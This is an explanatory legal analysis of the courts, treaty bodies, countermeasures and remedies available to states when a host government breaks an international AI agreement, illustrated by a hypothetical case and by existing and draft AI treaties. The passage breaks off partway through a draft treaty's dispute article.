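# Legal and institutional recourse for states under international AI agreements

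## What is recourse, and who would need it against whom?

Recourse is any procedure or lawful step open to a state when another party breaks a promise to it. The state might bring a case before a court, ask a treaty's governing council for a vote, request an inspection, or retaliate within the limits of international law. A remedy is what the state obtains this way, which can be an order to stop, the return of what it lost, money, or permission to retaliate. Governments have long experience of such disputes in arms control, foreign investment and joint ventures between states. They have almost none in artificial intelligence, where a few companies in two countries build the most capable systems and most other governments depend on what those companies, and the states that regulate them, promise to do.

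The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, raises the matter in passing. His subject is ownership. Under open global investment (OGI), companies that sell shares to buyers around the world would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people across most kinds of work. The host state, where the company has its base and whose laws govern it, would go on regulating the company and could still halt a dangerous model, but it would promise not to take the company over. Bostrom mostly writes about the United States as host, and adds that any technologically capable country could play the part. He then lists six channels through which other governments could exert influence:

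1. They can buy shares, which carry votes and a part of the profits. (Bostrom floats a ceiling of perhaps 20% for any single country.)
2. They can regulate the company's products at home, and may be able to shut it out of their markets if it does not comply.
3. If the company is a public benefit corporation, a type of US company whose charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit, they could sue it in US courts for neglecting that purpose.
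4. They can put diplomatic and economic pressure on the host government, and so on the company indirectly.
5. If governments have made agreements, formal or informal, about responsible AI or about the company's autonomy, they may have "institutional or legal recourse" under those agreements.
6. If the company keeps data centres or other assets on their territory, they may be able to seize these as a last resort when the host goes back on its side of the bargain. Bostrom also imagines a technical equivalent, in which several countries hold cryptographic keys and the data centres run only while enough of those countries keep sending a signed approval.

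Bostrom gives recourse under agreements a single sentence and names no court, procedure or remedy. In an appendix added in August 2025, Bostrom says that if Congress overrides a treaty with a later statute, the other parties have no legal recourse inside the United States. This covers only US courts and leaves open what those parties could obtain from an international tribunal, from a body that the treaty sets up, or by their own action.

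The channels also depend on one another. Delaware, whose law governs most large US companies, lets only shareholders with at least 2% of the stock (or $2 million worth in a listed company, if that is less) sue over a corporation's public benefit, so a government has to buy shares before it can sue. Seizing a foreign company's data centre is ordinarily unlawful, but a government that does so has a much better defence if the host state broke a legal obligation first. In international law, a countermeasure is a normally unlawful, non-forcible act that a wronged state may take to make the wrongdoer comply. An agreement can therefore matter even to a government that never goes to court, because it creates the obligation that the host has to break before a countermeasure becomes available.

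### What kind of promise, against whom, and before which body

A political declaration can look much like a treaty, but it records intentions rather than creating legal obligations. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, and it obliges the parties to perform in good faith. A state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible to the other parties. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, is a political declaration. No court could enforce it against a signatory that ignored it, but the signatory's reputation would suffer, and other governments could respond with unfriendly but lawful acts such as cancelling a visit or ending a research programme.

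A document's title does not settle whether it is a binding treaty or a non-binding declaration. In 1994 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states, held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain bound both countries, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a treaty. A declaration is also easier to leave. A government can abandon one by announcing it publicly, whereas the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal from a treaty with no exit clause unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it (Finke 2026, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*).

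Bostrom's phrase "formal or informal" covers both sorts of document. States have little legal recourse under the informal sort, but they can still have institutional recourse. For example, the G8 had no founding treaty, yet its other members suspended Russia in 2014.

Treaties bind the states that join them, so a foreign government cannot sue an AI company under a treaty for training a model that the treaty forbids. It has to bring its claim against the host state and show that the state broke a promise, such as to pass a law, license training runs or stop a particular run. Claims against the company itself fall under national law, and can rest on a customer's contract, a shareholder's rights or the rules of a country where the company does business. These claims are often quicker, but they can only help with what the company controls. If the host state has ordered the company to stop serving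 foreigners, a supply contract is of little use to a foreign ministry, because the company can answer that it had to obey.

Finally, forms of recourse differ in who decides. A court or tribunal applies law to facts, and its ruling binds the parties. But an international court can rule only on states that have consented to its jurisdiction. The usual way to consent in advance is a jurisdiction clause, a treaty article that allows a named court or tribunal to decide the parties' disputes. Institutional remedies, such as a vote of censure, an inspection or the suspension of a member's rights, come from an organisation's members or officials. They can arrive sooner than a ruling, and inspectors can uncover facts that would take years to reach a judge. But members vote for political reasons, and a host state important enough to be worth constraining usually has allies on the organisation's council,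 if not a veto.

Many agreements combine the two. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty to restrict AI development, takes its article on disputes largely from the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an executive council may offer to mediate, suggest a deadline for a settlement and recommend sanctions after a serious breach. The parties can also take a case to the ICJ.

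### Three kinds of agreement

A treaty limiting AI development is the closest to arms control. In the version Finke analyses, the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Finke notes that the cap would slow progress but not stop it, since better data and algorithms would still bring improvements. Each party owes its promise to all the others, and a breach endangers everyone. A breach is therefore serious but hard to bring a claim over, because there may be no state that can show a loss of its own. States outside the treaty face the same danger but have no claim under it.

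A joint AI project is an AI developer that several states own and govern under a treaty. Its advocates usually model it on either CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, the satellite consortium in which member countries held shares and voted largely in proportion to their investment and use. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) weighs the case for and against such a project before describing a preferred design. Members would want votes, access to the technology and a share of any earnings, and they would fear that the host will shut them out once the work succeeds. Bostrom's 2025 appendix describes a precedent in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war unless both sides ended it. Congress cut Britain off in 1946 with the McMahon Act, and Britain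 built its own bomb at great expense.

An assurance of autonomy is a host state's promise not to nationalise, commandeer or specially tax an AI company, or force out its foreign shareholders. OGI depends on this promise. Bostrom would like to see it in laws and treaties but considers informal pledges better than nothing. The form matters a great deal to other governments. A promise in a treaty is owed to the other parties, who can invoke it. A promise in a domestic statute is owed mainly to the company and its investors, and a later legislature can repeal it. A promise made in a president's speech may not create rights for anyone.

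A single host state could make all three promises, and they can conflict. Suppose a company refuses to respect a training limit and its government takes it over to enforce the limit. The government has then kept one promise by breaking another, or can at least argue that it has. OGI allows the host to regulate, so the argument would depend on whether the takeover went further than safety required.

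### The case of H, P and C

A hypothetical case makes these distinctions easier to test. Host state H is home to company C, a leading AI developer. P is a participating state, meaning a state other than the host that has joined the agreement, project or shareholding in question. P and H are both parties to a treaty that limits the computing power used in training, P owns 5% of C, and one of C's data centres is in P's territory. H has also given an assurance of autonomy, and much of P's recourse will depend on whether H gave it in a treaty or in a looser form.

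In breach one, H lets C exceed the agreed training limit. P wants the run stopped before the model is finished. Money is almost useless as a remedy because it can't undo the creation of a dangerous system. P's interests are also divided, because a stronger model may well raise the value of its shares.

In breach two, H takes control of C and cuts off foreign customers and shareholders. Money can partly compensate for the lost shares, because a tribunal can value a 5% holding, though the parties will disagree about how much of C's future earnings to count. Money does much less to make up for the loss of service, because if P's hospitals and network defences run on C's models, P wants the service restored.

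| P's position | Breach one: C exceeds the limit | Breach two: H takes C over |
|---|---|---|
| Party to the treaty | Claim against H for failing to hold C to the limit; request for an inspection | Claim against H, if the assurance of autonomy is in a treaty with P |
| Owner of 5% of C | Votes and questions at shareholders' meetings, too few to decide anything alone | Claim against H for the value of the shares |
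| Territory of a data centre | Power to regulate or close that site, useful only if the run depends on it | Possession of the building and its chips, though C's engineers and perhaps its models are elsewhere |

P could also face claims. If P seizes the data centre and a tribunal later finds that H had broken no obligation, H or C's other shareholders may have a good case against P. If C were instead a joint AI project, P would be a member with rights under the project's founding treaty, so it would probably go first to the project's council.

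P has a real parallel in the United Arab Emirates. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that the country has a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, and that in return it accepted US export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The chips there remain American, so hosting the campus does not by itself give the Emirates control over what runs on it.

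### Why the question is live in late 2026

The United States and China have 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI, and their companies have made virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Other governments are trying to reduce their dependence. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, but the models these countries train from scratch all lag far behind the frontier. More than three-fifths of the projects in the index disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve a US company. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese capabilities alone.

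In June 2026, a US export-control order led the developer Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that this left users in allied countries without any contractual remedy. They first advise states that depend on foreign models to negotiate guarantees of access, but they acknowledge the limits of such guarantees. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington, because the United States could still deny it GPS in a crisis and no assurance that it wouldn't was fully credible. Recourse is one way to make an assurance somewhat more credible, by attaching consequences to breaking it.

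How much P should care depends on its alternatives. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) sorts possible futures by the speed of progress and by the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and cheap or open ones. If the gap is small, P can replace C's model with one that anyone may download, and breach two is only an expensive inconvenience. If the gap is large and progress is fast, P has no substitute and most needs its recourse, but H also has the strongest reasons to defy it and keep C's models for itself. P also cannot count on material pressure to hold H to a training limit. Finke assumes that the parties to such a treaty could not switch off each other's data centres, and expects the great powers among them to comply mainly to protect their reputations.

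## What can a state claim under general international law when an AI agreement is broken?

Even if the treaty limiting training has no article on disputes, sanctions or compensation, P still has a claim, because international law has general rules on what follows when a state breaks an obligation. These rules apply unless the parties agreed on special ones. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify international law, adopted a statement of them in August 2001, the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary law, which binds states without their signature.

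If an AI treaty had no remedies of its own, P could still rely on the general rules, unless the drafters had clearly intended the treaty to replace them. In the *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (July 2025) on climate change, the Court applied the general rules because it found no sign that the parties to the climate treaties had meant to exclude them. It rejected some governments' argument that a treaty with its own procedures and institutions, such as the Paris Agreement with its compliance committee and loss and damage mechanism, displaces those rules. The opinion, which the UN General Assembly requested, is not binding, but it is the Court's fullest recent account of how a state answers for what private companies do.

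### How C's training run becomes H's breach

P must show that an act or omission is attributable to H and that it breached an obligation binding H at the time. P does not have to show harm, and H cannot defend itself by arguing that its own law permitted the conduct.

Attribution is the hard part of a claim about an AI company. H is responsible for the conduct of its ministries, legislature, courts and provincial governments, but not for that of a private company merely because the company is based there. Under the ILC Articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if the company is using governmental powers that the law has given it, if it acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own.

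If H's defence ministry ordered C to train the model, P could argue that the run was H's act. Funding C, even through a large government contract, would not be enough by itself. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but the court did not hold the country responsible for the rebels' abuses because it had not controlled the operations in which they occurred.

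The Court's 1980 judgment on the US embassy in Tehran suggests that P could more easily complain of what H failed to do. The militants who seized the embassy were not at first acting for Iran, but Iran was already in breach because it had done nothing to protect the building. The occupation itself became Iran's act only when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and decided to prolong it. The Court explained in the climate opinion that a state with a duty to regulate private actors is responsible for its own failure to regulate them, without any need to attribute their conduct to the state.

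How much P has to prove then depends on how the treaty words H's promise. If H promised that nobody on its territory will train a model above the limit, it has an obligation of result, and P only needs to prove that a run crossed the limit. If H promised to take appropriate measures against such runs, it has an obligation of conduct, and the test is due diligence, meaning whether H made the efforts reasonably expected of it. The Court found both kinds of obligation in the Paris Agreement. Parties must produce national climate plans, but they only have to use their best efforts to carry them out.

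Under the due diligence standard, the Court expects a state to have laws, administrative procedures and means of enforcement, and to use them vigilantly. The standard rises with the likelihood and severity of the harm, with scientific knowledge and with the state's resources, so a rich H with a technically able regulator must do more than a small country hosting one data centre. If H licenses training runs and inspects C's sites, but C deceives the inspectors with falsified records, P probably loses. P probably wins if H's regulator noticed the chip orders and the electricity use and chose not to ask about them. Breach one, in which H lets C exceed the limit, is closer to the second situation if P can show what H knew.

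A drawback of an obligation of result is that P would have no completed breach to complain of until C's run passed the limit. Under the ILC Articles, a state that must prevent an event is in breach only when the event occurs. Duties to license a run, assess its risks or notify the other parties fall due earlier, and the ICJ holds states to procedural duties like these separately from their substantive ones. If the treaty contains such duties, P can complain as soon as C starts a run that nobody has assessed.

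### A duty that exists without an AI treaty

P might also rely on a state's customary duty not to let activities on its territory seriously harm other states. This would matter most if P had never joined the treaty or H had left it. The duty goes back to an arbitration over a privately owned smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged land in Washington state. The tribunal held Canada responsible in 1941. The ICJ stated the duty more broadly in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

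In the climate opinion, the Court applied the environmental form of the duty to greenhouse gases. A risk of significant harm is enough to trigger the duty, and a state may not delay preventive action merely because the science is uncertain. The Court also considers probability and severity together, which suggests that even an unlikely catastrophe could trigger the duty.

Part of this applies easily to AI. The Court drew its account of due diligence from cases about river pollution, seabed mining, genocide and the Tehran hostages, so it isn't specific to climate, and a tribunal would very probably use it to judge H's conduct under an AI treaty. P's task would be simpler than a small island's in one respect. Every country emits greenhouse gases, so the Court had to explain how states could share responsibility for the result, whereas a frontier training run has one developer and a limited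 number of sites.

The duty to prevent harm is a weaker basis. The Court was interpreting a rule about the environment, and a model that helps criminals break into hospital networks does not cause environmental harm. P would have to persuade a tribunal to extend that rule, or rely on the 1949 version, which is broad enough to cover this harm but requires P to prove that H knew. The scientific evidence on AI is also less settled. The Court demanded a lot of states largely because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had repeatedly documented the danger. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI only in August 2025, and specialists still disagree widely about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

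Some lawyers think that states already have such a duty. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article in the Michigan Journal of International Law, says that existing regulation deals with narrower matters such as consumer safety and privacy, and argues for an international obligation to regulate AI development because it may pose a risk of human extinction. Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that technology leaders' own warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent. (Harold Koh was the US State Department's legal adviser under President Obama.) A treaty would serve P better than an argument from custom, since no international court has yet applied the duty to the training of an AI model.

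### Which states may bring the claim

A training limit protects every party, and P may be unable to show any loss of its own, but it can probably still sue. Under the ILC Articles, a state counts as injured if the wrongdoer owed the obligation to it individually, or owed it to a group that includes it and the breach either specially affects that state or radically changes the position of all the other parties as regards their further performance. For the last case, the ILC had in mind disarmament treaties, in which each party disarms because the others do. A cap on training fits this description well, since every government that held its own companies back has a reason to stop doing so if C pulls far ahead. P could then claim as an injured state, with the full range of remedies.

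If a tribunal disagreed, P could still sue on behalf of the group, but it could not claim money for itself. Where an obligation protects a collective interest, any party may demand that the wrongdoer stop the breach, promise not to repeat it, and make reparation to those it harmed.

The leading example is The Gambia v. Myanmar. The Gambia, a West African country, sued in November 2019 under the Genocide Convention over Myanmar's treatment of the Rohingya. Myanmar objected that The Gambia had not been harmed, and that the specially affected state was Bangladesh, to which hundreds of thousands of Rohingya had fled. The ICJ rejected the objection in July 2022 because all parties to the convention share an interest in preventing genocide, so any of them may demand compliance. In its climate opinion, the Court cited this judgment and reached the same conclusion about the climate treaties' main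 duties to cut emissions. It relied partly on passages in which the parties call climate change a common concern of humankind. A similar passage about dangerous training in an AI treaty could help P.

If H gives P an assurance of autonomy in a bilateral treaty, P needs none of this, because H owes that promise to P individually.

### What H would have to do

H must keep performing the treaty after a breach. If the run is still under way, H must also end the breach, even if no one has been harmed. In the climate opinion, the Court said that ending a breach may require a state to revoke laws and administrative measures, and that a court could order a state with an inadequate climate plan to adopt a proper one. By the same reasoning, a tribunal could order H to withdraw C's licence or to use whatever powers it has to halt the run.

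After the run has finished, the treaty's wording matters again because it determines whether the breach continues. A breach that consists of a completed act ends with the act, even if its effects last. If H and P agreed to limit only training, the breach is over and there is nothing left to stop. If the treaty also forbids keeping or deploying a model trained above the limit, the breach lasts as long as C has the model.

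Under the narrower treaty, P would have to ask for reparation. Restitution, a form of reparation, means restoring the situation that existed before the breach. Here that would require deleting the model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. H could answer that this is materially impossible, which would be true if someone had leaked the weights, or that the burden is out of all proportion to what P gains from restitution instead of money. C may have spent billions on the training run, but deletion would remove a danger to P that money cannot offset, so this second defence looks weaker than it would in an ordinary commercial dispute. Even after deletion, C's engineers would keep whatever they had learned from the run.

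Compensation covers any damage that a tribunal can value in money, including lost profits that P can establish. P must prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage, and if a model has not yet hurt anyone, there is little damage for a tribunal to value. Awards for environmental harm give some idea of what to expect. Costa Rica asked for about $6.7 million after Nicaragua dug channels through a protected wetland, and in 2018 the ICJ awarded less than $380,000. If the amount of damage is uncertain, the Court may exceptionally award a rough lump sum, but it still requires proof of causation.

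H owes satisfaction for any injury that neither restitution nor money can repair. Satisfaction can be an apology, an acknowledgement of the breach, or a court's formal declaration that H broke the law. A declaration would do nothing about the model, but it might help P persuade other governments to act.

### Could the ICJ hear the case?

A state can have a good claim but no court to take it to. In 1995, the ICJ declined to decide Portugal's case against Australia over Australia's treaty with Indonesia on the oil off East Timor. The court agreed that the right of peoples to self-determination concerns all states, but deciding the case would have required it to rule on the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to its jurisdiction. The Gambia could sue Myanmar at the ICJ only because both were parties to the Genocide Convention, which has a jurisdiction clause.

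H could agree to go to court after the dispute arises, but it would have little reason to. Apart from jurisdiction clauses, a state can deposit a declaration that accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general, towards any other state that has done the same. Iceland did so in February 2026, bringing the number of such states to 75 (Karsu 2026, *Iceland Recognizes ICJ’s Compulsory Jurisdiction*). The Centre for International Law's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, last updated in December 2024, lists the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and Canada, but not the United States or China.

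| State | Accepts the ICJ in general? | Background or limits |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Ended its acceptance in 1986, after the Court took up Nicaragua's case over the Contras |
| China | No | In 1972 the People's Republic disowned the previous government's acceptance of 1946 |
| Russia | No | Has never accepted |
| France | No | Ended its acceptance in 1974, during litigation over its nuclear tests |
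| United Kingdom | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries; requires six months' notice |
| Germany | Yes | Excludes disputes over its armed forces abroad and over military use of its territory |
| Japan | Yes | Excludes states that accepted less than a year before suing |
| India | Yes | Excludes disputes over a multilateral treaty unless all its parties join the case |
| Canada | Yes | Excludes disputes with Commonwealth countries; requires six months' notice |

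H is most likely to be the United States or China, so P cannot count on general declarations. P may not have made one either. For example, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates both have large AI ambitions, and neither has made a declaration.

Even when both states have made declarations, the exclusions can defeat a claim. Declarations are reciprocal, so H can invoke the exclusions in P's declaration as well as its own. Verdragenbank's *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, the Dutch government's record of that treaty, includes Poland's latest declaration, which has excluded disputes about environmental protection since January 2025. Poland also requires six months' notice of any case, and a training run could be over by then. A state that accepts the Court only when it discovers a breach would have to wait a year before suing Australia or Japan.

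An older treaty may contain a usable jurisdiction clause. Nicaragua and Iran sued the United States under commercial treaties from the 1950s, and the United States has similar treaties with Japan and Germany. But the Court can then judge only breaches of the older treaty. This might help P in breach two, if H takes foreigners' shares in C, but it would not help with a training limit. For breach one against the United States or China, P realistically needs a jurisdiction clause in the AI treaty itself.

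### Interim orders

With such a clause, P should first ask for an interim order, which the Court can make long before it decides the case. P has to show that the Court appears to have jurisdiction, that the rights it claims are plausible, and that those rights face a real and imminent risk of irreparable prejudice. H would probably reply that the model is harmless. P can avoid much of that argument by claiming a right to have the limit respected, because completing the run would destroy that right whatever the model could do.

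In 2001 the Court held that its interim orders are binding, a point on which states had disagreed. The case concerned Walter LaGrand, a German citizen sentenced to death in Arizona. The authorities had not told him of his right to consular help until about fourteen years after his conviction. In March 1999 Germany asked the Court to stop his execution. Within a day the Court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent it, but Arizona executed him. The Court held in its 2001 judgment that the United States had breached the order.

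The Gambia obtained its interim order in January 2020, about ten weeks after it sued. The Court ordered Myanmar to prevent genocidal acts, preserve evidence and report regularly on the measures it had taken. P could ask for a similar order requiring C to pause the run, preserve its training logs and report how much computing power it has used. The logs might be useful even if the pause came too late, because P would need them to prove the breach.

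### Countermeasures

If H has not consented to any court's jurisdiction, P can judge for itself that H is in breach and respond with countermeasures, at the risk that a tribunal later disagrees.

The ILC Articles limit P's use of countermeasures. P must first call on H to comply, notify it of the decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to preserve its rights before notifying H or offering talks. P may suspend only obligations it owes H, and only temporarily. Its aim must be to make H comply rather than to punish it, so P should choose reversible measures as far as possible and must end them once H complies. It may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or the inviolability of diplomats, or ignore a dispute procedure that applies between the two states. If H stops the run and the dispute is before a tribunal that can bind both sides,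 P must suspend its countermeasures, unless H is obstructing the procedure in bad faith.

A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury. In 1978 an arbitral tribunal accepted an American plan to bar certain French flights to Los Angeles, after France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris. In 1997 the ICJ ruled that Czechoslovakia had responded disproportionately when it diverted most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory after Hungary had abandoned a joint dam project. Tribunals also consider the gravity of the breach, which would allow P a stronger response if an unlawful training run endangered many countries. No tribunal has yet decided what response to such a run would be proportionate.

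C's data centre is the obvious target. An investment treaty with H might oblige P not to interfere with the site, and P could suspend that obligation by closing the site until the run stopped. Closing the site is reversible, unlike dismantling the hardware or wiping the disks.

Three arbitrations against Mexico suggest that P could nonetheless have to compensate C. Mexico had taxed soft drinks made with corn syrup and defended the tax as a countermeasure against the United States in a dispute over the sugar trade. American syrup producers claimed compensation under the North American Free Trade Agreement, and all three tribunals rejected Mexico's defence. Two of them reasoned that the agreement gave investors rights of their own, which Mexico could not suspend because of their government's conduct. P could reply that the syrup producers were bystanders, whereas C trained the forbidden model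 itself. It is hard to say whether that would persuade a tribunal.

States that are not injured have a less certain right to take countermeasures. The ILC could not agree whether they may do so in the common interest, and preserved only their right to take "lawful measures", which it did not define. P therefore has another reason to argue that an unlawful run injures every party to the treaty.

### Suspending the treaty

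P can also stop performing the training treaty itself. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows this after a material breach, meaning a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. A run well above the limit would qualify. (The United States never ratified the convention, but the ICJ regards the rules on breach as largely customary.)

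If H and P are the only parties, P may suspend the treaty or end it. If there are more parties, the others may unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either for H alone or for everyone. A party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and H. If the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach radically changes every party's position, any party except H may suspend its own obligations altogether. The convention normally requires three months' notice, except in cases of special urgency. Unlike a countermeasure, suspension doesn't have to be proportionate to the injury.

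The United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in February 2019, citing a Russian missile that it considered a violation. Russia denied the violation and suspended the treaty in turn. The American withdrawal took effect six months later and ended the treaty, while Russia still had the missile in service.

Suspension is almost useless to P because P has no frontier developer to release from the limit, and if other parties released theirs, the number of dangerous runs would rise. It is more useful to a state that has frontier companies. In the treaty between the NATO countries and China that Finke analyses, the prospect of China suspending its obligations would give the United States a stronger reason to restrain American companies than a claim by a small party would.

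A state cannot make a treaty's jurisdiction clause inoperative by declaring the treaty suspended, as the ICJ held in 1972 in a dispute between India and Pakistan over flights. P could therefore suspend the training limit and still sue H under the treaty. H could not avoid the court by alleging that P had broken the treaty first.

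## What remedies do signed and drafted AI treaties contain?

Neither the first treaty devoted to AI nor the most detailed draft treaty to limit AI training has a jurisdiction clause. Both leave disputes between states to meetings of governments.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe (2024) opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is separate from the European Union. Parties to the convention commit to keeping the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Countries outside Europe may sign if they took part in the negotiations, as the United States, Canada and Japan did. China did not take part, so it could join only if every existing party agreed to invite it.

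The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the three. Even if four more signatories, including three member states, ratified in December 2026, the convention would not take effect until 1 April 2027. The Council of Europe counts all G7 countries among the signatories, although France, Germany and Italy are included only through the EU's signature. The United States signed under President Biden on the day the convention opened for signature, but has not ratified it. Its only current obligation is to refrain from defeating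 the convention's object and purpose, and it could end that obligation by announcing that it will not join.

Even if the convention were in force and both H and P had ratified it, it would not cover either of P's two complaints. Article 3 excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. C's forbidden training run is research and development of this kind, and the convention sets no limit on computing power anyway. Article 3 also excludes national defence, and it does not require a party to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these respect international law and the party's democratic institutions. H would surely describe its takeover of C as protecting its national security. P's lost shares and lost service are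 economic matters, and the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI, according to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024).

H has some choice over its obligations regarding private companies. The full obligations apply to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and it declares how it will do so. Norway has declared that it will apply the full obligations to private actors. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act, and Ukraine has promised "other appropriate measures". A party can amend its declaration at any time, so H could loosen its commitments about C without leaving the treaty.

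The convention's "Remedies" chapter covers remedies for people rather than states. If H's immigration service used C's model to refuse visas to P's citizens, H would have to document the system, give the applicants enough information to contest the decision, and let them complain to a competent authority. H would also need an independent domestic body to oversee its compliance. But H has to provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" and in a way that is consistent with its own legal system. The chapter therefore mostly makes existing human rights duties more concrete.

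The Council of Europe's convention gives one state much less recourse against another. Under Article 29, parties that disagree about the convention seek a settlement through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice. Both must agree on the means, so H can reject every court that P suggests. They may also go to the Conference of the Parties, a meeting of all the governments that have joined. The Conference can help them reach a friendly settlement and recommend how to interpret the text, but it cannot order H to do anything. P cannot force a meeting by itself. The Council's Secretary General convenes the Conference when necessary, and must do so if a majority of the parties or the Committee of Ministers, the Council's governing body, requests it.

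Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on how it applies the convention to public authorities and companies. P could at least quote H's own reports against it. The convention contains only one penalty. The Conference may restrict the participation of a state that the Council of Europe has expelled for serious violations of its principles, as it expelled Russia in 2022, or of a state with which the Council has broken off relations on similar grounds.

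European governments have stronger recourse under older treaties. Any party to the European Convention on Human Rights can sue another before the court in Strasbourg. If H and P were both parties and H's police used AI to violate human rights, P could sue H there. In July 2025, the court ruled for Ukraine and the Netherlands against Russia in a case that included the downing of flight MH17. Within the EU, one member state can take another to the Court of Justice for failing to apply the AI Act. Neither court has jurisdiction over the United States or China.

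### Other commitments of 2025 and 2026

The AI summits in Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026 ended with declarations that, like the one from Bletchley, create no legal obligations. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. The UN General Assembly resolution that created the scientific panel in August 2025 also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss policy. P cannot bring a complaint to either body. The panel's reports might still help P in a case elsewhere, because H would find it hard to deny knowing about a danger the panel had described.

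On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a pact at the White House, officially named the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Its four voluntary steps include internal controls, an independent outside auditor to test them, and a committee of each company's board to evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the pact "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. According to the pact, it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the pact leaves the companies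 free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

No foreign government is a party to the pact, so P has no claim under it as a state. P might have a claim as a shareholder. If C falsely told investors that it was keeping the commitment, those who bought shares relying on that statement could sue in US courts. They could recover money if the share price fell when the truth came out, but the suit would not stop a training run.

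*We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, sets out plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it can reach the two hosts that matter most to P. But it works by consensus and its declarations are political. If the Compact takes the same form, P's recourse would be to cite the text at a meeting.

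As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits how large a model a company may train, so the remedies that such a treaty might contain can be found only in drafts.

### The fullest draft

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a California nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they offer the text as an example and its numbers as best guesses.

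Article IV bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that make up training, and requires approval for runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The ban is strict enough to cover DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, which used about three times the permitted amount. Each party agrees not to permit any entity in its jurisdiction to exceed the limit, which seems to be an obligation of result. A party alleging a breach would not have to prove the purpose of the run, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence.

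Some of the most useful provisions for P apply before any dispute. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be on site and approve in writing every run above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, and either country's inspectors can refuse. The Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's expert staff, can order a pause if worrying capabilities appear during training. A party that discovers an illegal run must report and halt it. These steps could stop a model before C finishes it, whereas a court might need weeks to issue even an interim order.

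Article XI lays down what happens when one party suspects another:

1. P notifies H of its concern and informs the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, and the Director-General, who heads the technical staff.
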